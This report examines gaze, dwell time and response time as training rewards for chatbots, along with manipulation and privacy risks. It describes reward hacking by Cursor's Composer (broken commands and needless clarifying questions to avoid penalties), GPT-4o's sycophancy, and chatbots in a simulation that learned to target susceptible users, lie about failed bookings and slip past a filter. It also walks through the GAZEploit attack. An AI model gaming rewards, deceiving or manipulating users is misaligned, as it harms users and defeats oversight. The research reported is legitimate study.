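*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which selecting answers by reward lowers their quality. A model gives a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward combines quality with an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the bad answer, so the bad answer scores highest at 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the good answer and 0.48 for the mediocre one.

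This reward correlates with quality at 0.88 across the model's ordinary output, because the bad answer is rare. The table shows what happens when a system draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

| Answers drawn | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 19 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Selecting the highest-reward answer from a few samples helps, because it mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. With more samples, the bad answer that earns the highest reward appears more often, and it is selected whenever it appears. The reward keeps rising, so someone who watched only the reward would think the answers were steadily improving.

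Experiments with reward models have found a similar rise and fall. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a developer can safely go with a given amount of data. They measured the distance between the trained model and the original one by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is larger the more the probabilities of the answers have changed. Picking the best of 100 answers corresponds to a divergence of about 3.6. Their theory gives the attainable gain as roughly proportional to

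√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no more real improvement and may do damage. They tested the part of the formula that concerns data, using a large reward model in place of human judges and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well. It implies that 500 times as much data raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

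Aouad and colleagues liken the problem to picking the best of many independent normal draws using noisy comparisons, which is similar to the dwell example. But their comparisons are right on average, so more data brings the reward model closer to the truth. Dwell time reflects confusion as well as value, so more dwell data would only give a more precise estimate of the two added together.

### Heavy tails

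The damage selection can do also depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than exponentially. Suppose value is still normal with a standard deviation of 1, but confusion is heavy-tailed, with a 1/x² chance of exceeding any x above 1. Value is then only about 0.2 above average among answers with a dwell time above 10, and about 0.02 above average among those with a dwell time above 100, because an extremely long dwell time is almost always due to confusion alone. If confusion were normal with the same spread as value, any answer with a dwell time above 10 would be expected to have a value at least 5 above average.

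Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They treat the reward as true value plus an independent error and keep only answers whose reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the gain in true value shrinks to zero if the error has a heavy enough tail, but grows without limit if the tail is light enough and value has no upper limit.

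Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its original behavior, often measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty does not reliably help when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose one answer in a million gets a reward of 1,000, perhaps because it freezes the page and people leave the tab open. If training makes that answer a thousand times more common, the average reward rises by about 1, but the divergence is only 0.006, so the penalty would be tiny.

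Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two ordinary reward models mostly looked light-tailed, but dwell time may behave differently. On WeChat, the logarithm of dwell time followed a roughly bell-shaped curve, and a quantity whose logarithm is normally distributed is heavy-tailed. This curve describes how dwell time varies between visits, so it suggests but doesn't prove that the error in an answer's average dwell time is also heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case, and WeChat's weighting curve is bounded.

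The reassuring part of their result assumes that error and value are independent, which they doubt is true in practice. Independence seems unlikely for dwell time, because a confusing answer is usually also less valuable.

### What each signal would reward

If a developer rewarded answers for being chosen quickly, instead of using response time only to interpret choices, training would favor answers whose merit is easy to see at a glance. Xing lists fluency, length, format and confidence among the features that people can check with little effort.

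Suppose correcting a subtle mistake is worth 4 to the user, but annotators barely notice it (β = 0.05 in Xing's formula), while a tidier layout is worth 1 and everyone notices it (β = 1). The correction raises the log odds of choosing the answer by 0.2, and the layout raises them by 1. In a drift-diffusion model with a boundary of 1, people take an average of 1.00 units of time to choose the corrected answer over the original, and 0.92 to choose the tidier one. The layout therefore gets more credit from both the choices and their speed, although the correction is worth more to the user.

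Training could also produce quick choices without improving anything. If the chatbot writes both answers in a comparison, it can get a fast, nearly unanimous choice by making one of them plainly bad. An urgent tone might also speed people up by making them choose with less care.

Rewarding dwell time favors length, as it does in recommender systems, so a chatbot could earn more reward by padding its answers. It also favors leaving the main point until the last paragraph, since that keeps people scrolling. Dividing the time by the number of words removes the advantage of length but rewards writing that people have to read slowly. In the OASST-ETC recordings, people spent slightly more time per word on the worse answers.

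Rewarding gaze favors whatever catches the eye. Holmes and Zanker (2013), in *Investigating preferences for color-shape combinations with gaze driven optimization method*, describe eye movements as the result of both how much something stands out and how attractive it is. A chatbot that can use bold type, pictures or animation could make its answers stand out more without making them more attractive. A factual correction in plain type would get no extra reward unless people happened to look at it for longer.

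These are predictions based on how the signals work. No published experiment appears to have trained a language model on people's gaze or response times over several rounds, collecting new reactions in each round. Chang and colleagues trained their chatbots for only one round.

### Patterns bred by gaze

*A Gaze-Driven Evolutionary Algorithm to Study Aesthetic Evaluation of Visual Symmetry* (Makin, Bertamini and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that bred patterns of 12 dots according to where people looked. The program started with 48 random patterns and showed a person 16 of them, four at a time for about five seconds. It scored these mainly by how long the person looked at each one, and estimated scores for the rest. It then replaced the 32 lowest-scoring patterns with combinations of high-scoring ones, with some random changes. Each run lasted 20 generations.

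The 54 participants were split equally among three conditions. The patterns' symmetry increased most when people looked for symmetry, less when they looked for patterns they liked, and not at all when they had no instructions. Yet most people, when asked, rate symmetrical patterns as more beautiful.

Gaze therefore worked as a training signal over many rounds, but the content it selected depended on what people were trying to do. A chatbot user may be looking for a fact, checking an answer for mistakes or idly scrolling. If the user is checking for mistakes, training on gaze would reward passages that look suspicious. The result also suggests that people's gaze may reveal little about their preferences when nobody has asked them to judge.

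Holmes and Zanker ran a similar experiment with colored shapes for ten generations, scoring each shape only by how long people looked at it. They told their six participants to look for the most pleasing shape of a given kind. The color preferences that emerged were consistent for each person and differed between people. This is encouraging for personalization, but again the participants knew what to look for.

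### Are signals safer if people cannot fake them?

Reactions that people can't fake seem to have an advantage over ratings. A group of users can agree to give an answer a thumbs-down, and someone who wants a chatbot to misbehave can reward it for doing so. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as sometimes adversarial. Such users would find it harder to coordinate how long their eyes rest on each paragraph.

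The advantage is smaller than it looks, because people who know about these reactions can fake some of them. In pilot runs for the dot experiment, Makin and colleagues found that they could deliberately steer the patterns towards symmetry or a vertical axis. People can also slow down their choices on purpose.

Using reactions that are hard to fake protects only against dishonest users. The model can still change what people see to trigger those reactions, and it can do so more reliably when they are more automatic. For example, if sudden movement on a screen reliably draws the eyes, a model rewarded for gaze learns to add movement, even though every recorded glance is genuine.

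A person also can't easily withhold or correct a reaction they don't control. Suppose a chatbot learns to end its answers with a compliment because this gets more hearts. Users who grow tired of the compliments can stop giving hearts, and the next round of training will have data showing that compliments no longer work. But users who are annoyed by flashing text may still look at it. This reaction may weaken as they get used to the flashing, whether or not they approve of it.

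People can use a misleading signal to communicate what they want. One participant in the music experiment by Cen and colleagues gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they loved the band and wanted to hear more punk. An involuntary reaction would have shown that they disliked the song, but not that they wanted more punk. Signals that people can't fake are therefore attractive for measuring reactions in an experiment that doesn't change what people see next, but being unfakeable is a poor reason to use them as a reward.

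### People who know what is tracked

The music experiment also shows how people adapt when their behavior has consequences for them. Cen and colleagues told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the others that the study was about what music people in general like. The songs were random for everyone, so better recommendations could not explain any difference in behavior.

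In a five-minute session, people who expected recommendations liked or disliked an average of 3.6 more songs than people who did not. They also skipped 3.0 more times within the first five seconds of a song, and they listened to each song for less time. Cen and colleagues think these people were sorting through the songs quickly to give the algorithm more information. A system that counted short listening as dislike would have rated them as enjoying the music less.

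The evidence that people change their dwell time because they know an algorithm tracks it is weaker. Participants who learned about the tracking did not noticeably change their average listening time. Their listening times varied more from song to song, as they would if participants stayed longer on songs they wanted more of and left others sooner. But the difference from people who were told nothing about the algorithm was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

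In the survey afterward, one participant described leaving uninteresting items quickly because otherwise "the algorithm may think I am interested". Cen and colleagues estimate that 47% of participants adapt their behavior on the platforms they use. This estimate is rough because it averages ten separate sessions in which ChatGPT classified the written answers, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

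Old data becomes unreliable when people adapt. If a reward model learns what a long dwell means from people who don't know they are being timed, its predictions may be wrong once they find out. Cen and colleagues also warn that a new algorithm could get more clicks because users are trying to correct it. A developer could easily mistake the extra clicks for success.

### Chatbots trained on other reactions

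The closest evidence on chatbots comes from systems trained on heart reactions, thumbs ratings and users' responses to code. None of these systems learned from gaze or response times.

Han and colleagues trained versions of Meta's chatbot with different weights on predicted hearts, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

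| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. Both trained versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the one with the heavier weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user typed gibberish. The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely give them hearts. Safety scores fell in both versions.

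The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, while the answers stayed about the same length. Hearts rose 28% overall, but only from about 1 to 1.28 per 1,000 messages. They increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Most people who received the new answers never reacted to them, so the hearts are little evidence of what those people thought.

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had held sycophancy in check. It did not isolate how much the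 ratings contributed. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before OpenAI launched the update, some of its expert testers felt that something was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it decided to launch. It finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

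The trial with users was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the model had been trained to earn. If training teaches a model to please people when they rate it, its ratings in a trial should improve whether or not its answers are good for them. A developer who trained a chatbot on dwell time and then checked it by measuring dwell time would have the same problem. Averages can also hide harm to the users most susceptible to flattery.

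A thumbs-up is deliberate, so the episode shows that a signal can be unsafe to optimize even when people control it. People may sincerely approve of flattery when they read it. But they can also complain later, and OpenAI says it monitored user feedback in the days before the withdrawal.

Training on live use has since become much faster. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a test with users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

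Composer also learned two ways to avoid low rewards. The training system originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid tool command, such as a broken request to read a file. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a bad score. Cursor responded by counting these commands as failures. Composer later learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. This would have sharply reduced the number of edits if Cursor had not noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

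Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people who need to get work done notice when the model doesn't help. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. Dwell time and gaze may not meet that condition. A user whose code doesn't work has an obvious reason to object, but someone who spends an extra minute on a padded answer may not realize that anything went wrong.

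Gaze and dwell recordings also have gaps like those Composer exploited. A webcam loses track of the eyes when someone turns away, and a developer may discard very short visits as accidental. If those sessions drop out of the training data, a model could avoid bad scores by making dissatisfied users look away or leave at once.

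## Can a system that reads these signals steer people's choices?

A system that measures hesitation and gaze while someone is deciding can act before they finish. If a shopper is wavering between two phones, the website could wait until they are looking at the more expensive one and then ask them to choose. It could also put a bright border around that phone. Or it could spend several months beforehand showing them content that makes them care more about cameras, so that they already want the expensive phone when they compare the two. Experiments on people have tested timed prompts and ways of drawing attention to an option, but the evidence that training can teach a system to change what people want comes almost entirely from simulations.

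*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines influence as a change in how a person's preferences develop, compared with how they would have developed without the system. The same comparison works for a single choice. Influence can be welcome, for instance when a tutoring program gets a student interested in chemistry. Manipulation here means influence that a person doesn't notice or understand, and would have objected to beforehand if they had. Laws that ban manipulation have their own definitions. Training can produce manipulation without anyone intending it.

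### Waiting for the right moment

Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, tested whether people's answers to moral questions depend on when they have to give them. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then saw two answers on a screen, in this case "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". An eye tracker controlled how long the answers stayed up, though participants expected the time to be short and random.

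In the first experiment, with 20 people, the prompt to choose appeared once a person had looked at one answer for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other for at least 250. People chose the answer they had looked at longer 59.6% of the time, which shows only that gaze and choice are correlated.

The second experiment, with 20 new participants, tested whether the timing of the prompt affects the choice. Before each question, the computer randomly picked one answer as the target, then prompted the person to answer only after they had looked at the target for 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for 250. People chose the target 58.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if timing made no difference. In a third experiment, 21 people could also answer before the prompt, which they did in 21% of trials. In the remaining trials, they chose the target 55.4% of the time.

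No participants reported noticing a connection between their gaze and the prompt. Those in the third experiment rated the questions' importance at 4.9 out of 7 on average, and rated them just as important whether or not they had chosen the target, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

### The trials left out

The figure of 58.2% is probably too high. If a person didn't look at both answers for long enough within three seconds, the computer prompted them to choose anyway, and Pärnamets and colleagues left that trial out of the main analysis. This removed 15.8% of trials in the second experiment. The excluded trials weren't a random sample, because someone who firmly prefers the other answer may barely look at the target.

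Leaving out trials in which the gaze rule doesn't trigger the prompt can make timing appear to influence choices when it doesn't. Suppose people always give the answer they already prefer, and the target is that answer in half of all trials. The rule triggers the prompt in 95% of trials when the target is the preferred answer, but in only 75% when it isn't. People then choose the target in 56% of the remaining trials (95 out of every 170), even though they chose it in 50% of all trials.

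With all trials included, people chose the target 53.8% of the time in the second experiment and 53.3% in the third. Both results were still statistically significant.

Newell and Le Pelley raised this objection in 2018, after running an adjusted version of the experiment. They found that timing affected certain perceptual judgments, but the effect on moral questions disappeared when they counted every trial, according to *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements* (Falandays and Spivey, 2020). They concluded that subtle manipulations of gaze don't influence complex moral reasoning.

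Falandays and Spivey, who also co-wrote the original study, suspected that the reused questions were too one-sided for the new participants. They selected 36 moral questions that had split people no more unevenly than 60–40 in a pilot survey, and added 36 yes-or-no questions about facts and opinions that they had not balanced this way. Fifty-six students took part.

| | Balanced moral questions | Other questions |
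|---|---|---|
| Trials that ran out of time | 24% | 65% |
| Target chosen, without those trials | 62.7% | 65.7% |
| Target chosen, in those trials only | 20.2% | 40.2% |
| Target chosen, all trials | 52.3% | 49% |

The exclusion can be misleading, as the other questions show. The apparent effect was larger for them than for the moral questions, but it vanished when all trials were included. For the moral questions, 52.3% was significantly above chance in a simple test, but not in a stricter analysis that allowed for differences between participants and between questions (p = 0.09).

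*Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* (Falandays, Spevack and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Ghaffari and Fiedler that avoided the problem. The two answers appeared and disappeared in a pattern that imitated an earlier participant's gaze, so the researchers didn't have to drop any trials. People gave the same answer as the earlier participant 53% of the time on moral questions, but there was no effect on questions that set self-interest against helping others.

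The remaining effect is a shift of about two to four percentage points on questions that divide people almost evenly, and even that is uncertain. At 52.3%, the timing changes about one answer in 43. Pärnamets and colleagues didn't repeat the questions later, so we can't tell from their experiments whether anyone's moral views changed. A small push could still have lasting effects, because people tend to like an option more after choosing it, as Falandays and colleagues point out.

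### Making one option easier to see or reach

Drawing attention to an option can have a larger effect. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* describes an experiment in which people judged which of two faces was more attractive. Making them turn their eyes towards one face more often shifted their preference towards it by about 10%. Showing one face for longer without making them move their eyes had no such effect.

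An interface can also make one option slightly harder to reach. Falandays and colleagues had 80 students answer 72 questions with a mouse. On each question, the program cut the pointer's sideways speed to 45% whenever it moved away from a randomly chosen target answer. The students chose the target 51.4% of the time, a barely statistically significant effect, and none reported noticing that the pointer was slower in one direction. Unlike the timed prompt, the slowed pointer seemed to work about equally well on balanced moral questions and on the others.

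Neither method requires a system to read anyone's reactions, since a website can brighten a button or slow a pointer for everyone. Gaze data would help the site decide when to intervene, for example by showing that a shopper has overlooked the product the shop wants to sell. It might also show early on that someone is tempted. *Visual saliency influences ethical blind spots and (dis)honesty* reports two eye-tracking experiments in which people tended to look quickly at the option they would later report, even when that option was dishonest and paid more.

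Falandays and colleagues argue that even a bias of one or two percentage points could matter because people make so many small decisions through screens. This argument is more convincing for a company than for an individual. A shift of 1.4 points changes 14,000 out of a million choices, which could be worth a lot of money to a shop, but one person would have to make about 70 choices, on average, for one to change. Falandays and colleagues conclude that their results give little support to the idea that a system could manipulate a specific decision by a specific person.

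### Changing what people want

A recommender can raise engagement by learning what people like, but also by changing what they like, as *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains. Some tastes are easier to satisfy because there is more content for them. People with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones, and people who choose predictably are easier to recommend things to. A reward that counts only engagement does not penalize the system for moving people towards such tastes.

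An example from the 2024 paper shows when a system can raise its score by changing what a person wants. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and at first he values seeing one at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further one at +100. Showing him none is worth 0. The system can score its behavior by what Bob wants at each moment or by what he wanted originally.

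| Conspiracy theories shown | Total by Bob's preferences at the time | Total by his original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 |

A system that optimizes only the next step doesn't try to influence Bob, but one that looks three or more steps ahead and counts his reactions as they occur will always convert him. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for systems in which influence changes a person's preferences once and permanently. If the average reward after the change is higher than anything the system could earn without influencing the person, then influence earns more total reward over a long enough period, however much reward the system loses at first.

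Making a system plan less far ahead is only a partial remedy. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but erodes trust later, so a system that optimizes for the short term is rewarded for using it, while one that plans further ahead may not be.

The 2022 paper tested the effects of training on simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. These users drifted towards tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy, and their choices were more predictable at some points on the circle. The paper compared a short-sighted recommender with one that learned to maximize engagement over ten steps. It also scored the items users chose by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

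| Recommender | Engagement | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender drove most users to the same small region of the circle. They engaged more, but with things that had no value to them by their original tastes. The penalized version was trained on all three scores together, and its users stayed much closer to where they would otherwise have been. The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, although Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. That left the penalized recommender with less engagement than even the short-sighted one, which would matter to a company that earns money from engagement.

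The simulation shows that a system can learn to change people's tastes, but it doesn't show that real recommenders do this. The researchers deliberately chose conditions in which changing tastes would benefit the system, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. Real tastes may be harder to change, and friends, work and other websites also shape them.

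### Which version of the person decides

Bob ends up enjoying his conspiracy theories, so it isn't obvious that he has been wronged. Carroll and colleagues (2024) address this problem by comparing eight ways of deciding which preferences a system should serve.

Serving Bob's original preferences protects him only if training starts before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he already is one, the system will keep him one, even if he later begins to change his mind. Serving his final preferences is worse, because the system may then persuade him by any means as long as he approves in the end. The most cautious option is to act only if every version of Bob would prefer the result to having no system at all. In this example, that leaves only doing nothing. The researchers found that each of the eight rules either rewards some undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be useful.

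Under the definition used here, whether influence counts as manipulation depends on the person's views before it began, which also has a drawback. An app that secretly nudged a smoker into quitting would count as manipulative if the smoker would have objected beforehand, even if they were grateful a year later.

### Chatbots that single out susceptible users

Changing someone's tastes takes time, but a system can also exploit weaknesses people already have. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already been through safety training. The researchers trained the chatbot in repeated rounds, using new ratings each time.

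In one setting, simulated users discussed personal problems such as drug use. In others, they asked for help with a booking, advice on whether to try something harmful, or views on politics. When all the simulated users rewarded bad behavior, within a few rounds the chatbot was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

Williams and colleagues then made only some users in the personal-problems setting susceptible. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging them. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers report that this also happened when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

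A simple calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose a harmful answer gets +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else, while a good answer gets −1 from a susceptible user and +1 from anyone else. A chatbot that gives everyone good answers averages 0.96, while one that gives harmful answers to the susceptible 2% and good answers to everyone else averages 1.00. Training favors the second chatbot, but the average rises by only 0.04, so a developer watching it would have little reason to investigate.

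Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training.

The researchers tried two main remedies. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behavior fell only a little, but the chatbot did better on the standard tests, so it looked safer than it was. They also had another model, GPT-4o mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

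This is an early result from small models (27 billion parameters at most), and no real person took part. The researchers decided how susceptible users would behave, and they call their advice setting unrealistic. They argue that the findings matter as long as a small share of real users would reward harmful answers, which seems plausible. But most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and training over up to ten steps was too unstable to make the behavior noticeably worse. The experiments therefore show a chatbot exploiting existing weaknesses, but not gradually changing what people want.

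### What hesitation and gaze would add

None of the simulated systems had access to hesitation or gaze. Unlike clicks and ratings, which arrive after a person has decided, these signals could show how doubtful the person is and which option has their attention while they are still deciding. A system wouldn't need the final response time, because a choice that is still open after an unusually long time is probably a close one.

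The drift-diffusion model gives an idea of how much a system could steer choices if it could read a person's running total of evidence perfectly. In the model, the person chooses one option when the total reaches 1 and the other when it reaches −1. Suppose the system wants them to choose the first option. The system asks for an answer as soon as the total reaches 0.25, and the person picks that option because it is ahead. If the total reaches −1 first, they choose the other option as usual.

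| Person's preference | Target chosen without interruption | Target chosen with a perfectly timed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% |
| Other option, drift of 1 | 12% | 57% |
| Other option, drift of 2 | 2% | 36% |

In this idealized case, timing could overturn even fairly strong preferences. But no device can read the total, and gaze is a poor substitute. When Falandays and colleagues simulated the moral-question experiment with a model in which gaze affects the evidence, the timed prompt led to the target answer 56% of the time when the answers were equally attractive and 52% when they were not. The students in the real experiment chose it 52.3% and 49% of the time, respectively. The calculation also does not account for the possibility that people who are interrupted may refuse to answer or think again.

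The signals might also help a system find susceptible people, but noise is a serious obstacle here too. Suppose, though nobody has shown this, that 80% of susceptible users hesitate over a certain kind of offer, compared with 20% of other users. If 2% of all users are susceptible, only 7.5% of those who hesitate would be. With the rewards in the earlier calculation, a harmful answer would lose more approval than it gained. The simulated users were much easier to identify because their descriptions contained clear clues.

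Repeated measurements could overcome some of the noise. If a person hesitates on three occasions and the readings are independent, the chance that they are susceptible rises to 57%, and targeting them becomes worthwhile. A chatbot or shop that people use every day could collect that many readings quickly. But in practice the readings wouldn't be independent. If someone hesitates because they read slowly, all three readings will be wrong for the same reason.

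## What do these signals reveal about a person, and what does the law allow?

A company that records gaze to learn which answer someone prefers may also be collecting clues to their health, age and identity. *What Does Your Gaze Reveal About You?* (Kröger, Lutz and Müller, 2020) reviews research from many fields and finds that eye tracking can show identity, age, emotions, fears, interests, sexual preferences and various physical and mental illnesses. It concludes that gaze can reveal much more than people want or expect. *From Gaze to Data* (2025) extends the warning to generative AI, where a developer who feeds users' gaze to a model also gives it clues about their emotions and medical conditions.

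Such a list shows that a trait is related to how people look at things. But many of the experiments took place in laboratories and compared group averages, so the list doesn't show how well an app could detect the trait in an ordinary user.

### From identity to emotion

The largest tests concern identity. *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR* (Lohr, Proulx and colleagues, 2024) used eye recordings from 9,202 people, at about the quality of a consumer headset. The best model wrongly rejected a person less than 3% of the time while accepting the wrong person once in 50,000 comparisons. That is accurate enough to unlock a device, but picking one person out of a crowd is harder, because a search through a million people at that error rate would turn up about 20 strangers. The model also needed precise measurements of both eyes, which a webcam can't provide.

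Head and hand movements can also identify people outside the laboratory. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (Nair, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used recordings that 55,541 people made while playing a virtual-reality game at home. From 100 seconds of movement, its model identified the right player 94% of the time. A mouse provides much less information than a headset and two controllers, and tests of mouse-based identification have been far smaller.

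The best evidence about health comes from clinics. Jones, Klaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Eye-Tracking–Based Measurement of Social Visual Engagement Compared With Expert Clinical Diagnosis of Autism*, showed videos of social interaction to 475 children aged 16 to 30 months at six specialist clinics. Their eye-tracking test flagged 71% of the children whom specialists diagnosed with autism, and correctly cleared 81% of the others. Almost half of the 475 children had autism. If 3% of a wider group did, only about one in ten of the children the test flagged would be autistic. This would be a poor diagnosis, but a flagged child would still be more than three times as likely to be autistic as a child picked at random from that group, which could be enough for someone targeting advertising.

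Typing also carries health information. *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson's disease* (Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues, 2016) measured how long 85 people held down each key while they typed. About half had early Parkinson's. A score based on these times would rank a randomly chosen patient as more likely to be ill than a randomly chosen healthy person about 81% of the time. The participants typed under supervision, on equipment the researchers chose.

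Response times alone reveal something about a person's age. Older adults' non-decision times are on average 1.67 standard deviations longer than young adults'. If the times in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a random older person would have a longer non-decision time than a random young person 88% of the time. An analyst would need many choices from each person to measure non-decision time, and would find it harder to tell a 40-year-old from a 50-year-old than an older adult from a young one.

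The evidence on sexual interest comes only from laboratories. *The Eyes Have It* (Rieger and Savin-Williams, 2012) measured the pupils of 325 men and women watching erotic videos. On average, people's pupils widened more for the sex they said they were attracted to, and the pattern was clearer in men. These are differences between groups, so they don't show how often an app would be right about one person. Pupils also react to light, and an app has little control over the lighting where it is used.

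In *Identifying Emotional States using Keystroke Dynamics*, Epp, Lippold and Mandryk (2011) recorded the typing rhythms of 12 people during everyday computer use and asked them from time to time how they felt. Their software detected whether a person was in a given state, such as sadness, nervousness or hesitance, with 77–88% accuracy. Twelve people are too few to show whether this would work on strangers, but the study took place outside the laboratory, and developers of preference models would like to detect hesitance.

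### Permission without knowledge

Consent works best when people know what they are giving away. Someone who allows a website to use their webcam "to improve answers" can't tell what their gaze reveals. They also can't agree to share their interest in a paragraph while withholding signs of an illness, because the same recording contains both.

A recording can also come to reveal more than it did when the person agreed to it. Suppose a user lets a chatbot log their typing in 2026, and two years later a researcher publishes a better way to detect Parkinson's from typing. Anyone who kept the log could then apply the method to it, although neither the user nor the company could have foreseen this. Withdrawing consent might get the log deleted, but that would not change any model the company had already trained on it.

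A program that times someone's choices has no light to warn them, and people often miss warning signals even when there are some. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that 61% of adults did not correctly recognize the small blinking light on Meta's camera glasses as a recording signal. The finding comes from HateAid, a German campaign group that wants to stop sales of the glasses.

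### What products hand over

Product designers can protect people without relying on consent by never giving the data to apps. Products differ greatly in how far they do this:

| Product | What an app or website receives | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Vision Pro | The item a user selects, but not where they looked before | Apple withholds gaze |
| Meta Quest Pro | An estimate of where the user is looking | User allows or refuses |
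| Website using a webcam | The video, from which software can estimate gaze | User allows or refuses |
| Website without a camera | Mouse position, scrolling and time on the page | No browser prompt |

Users of the Vision Pro, Apple's headset, select something by looking at it and pinching their fingers together. According to Apple's privacy overview, the headset works out what the user is looking at and sends that information to the app only when they pinch. If the headset highlights a button because the user is looking at it, the app doesn't receive that information. An app that shows two answers can still measure how long the user took to choose one and how long they kept it open, so the policy protects gaze but not response time or dwell time.

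*GAZEploit* (2024) shows how gaze can leak despite such a policy. In video calls, a Vision Pro user appears as a lifelike avatar whose eyes move with the user's. The user types by looking at one key after another on a virtual keyboard, so anyone who can see the avatar can try to reconstruct what the user is typing without access to the headset.

The attack first estimates the direction of the avatar's gaze in each video frame. It then identifies stretches of typing, when people blink less and their eyes jump from point to point in a regular pattern. Each pause between jumps probably marks a key. Finally, the attack uses the area the gaze covers to estimate where the keyboard is, and lists the most likely keys for each pause.

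In a test on 30 people, the right character was among the attack's first five guesses 92% of the time for messages and 77% for passwords. The risk to a whole password is lower. If errors are independent, all the characters of an eight-character password would be among the guesses only about 12% of the time, and the attacker would still have some 390,000 combinations to try. Messages are more exposed because an attacker can use the patterns of ordinary language to work out missing characters.

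Apple fixed the problem in July 2024 by suspending the avatar while the virtual keyboard is in use. This stops the attack on typing, but the avatar's eyes still move at other times, so someone on the call could perhaps tell which part of a shared document the user is looking at.

### Meta's log of its employees' work

In April 2026 Meta told its staff about the Model Capability Initiative, a program for collecting training data from their computers. The program recorded US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with occasional screenshots, according to *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026).

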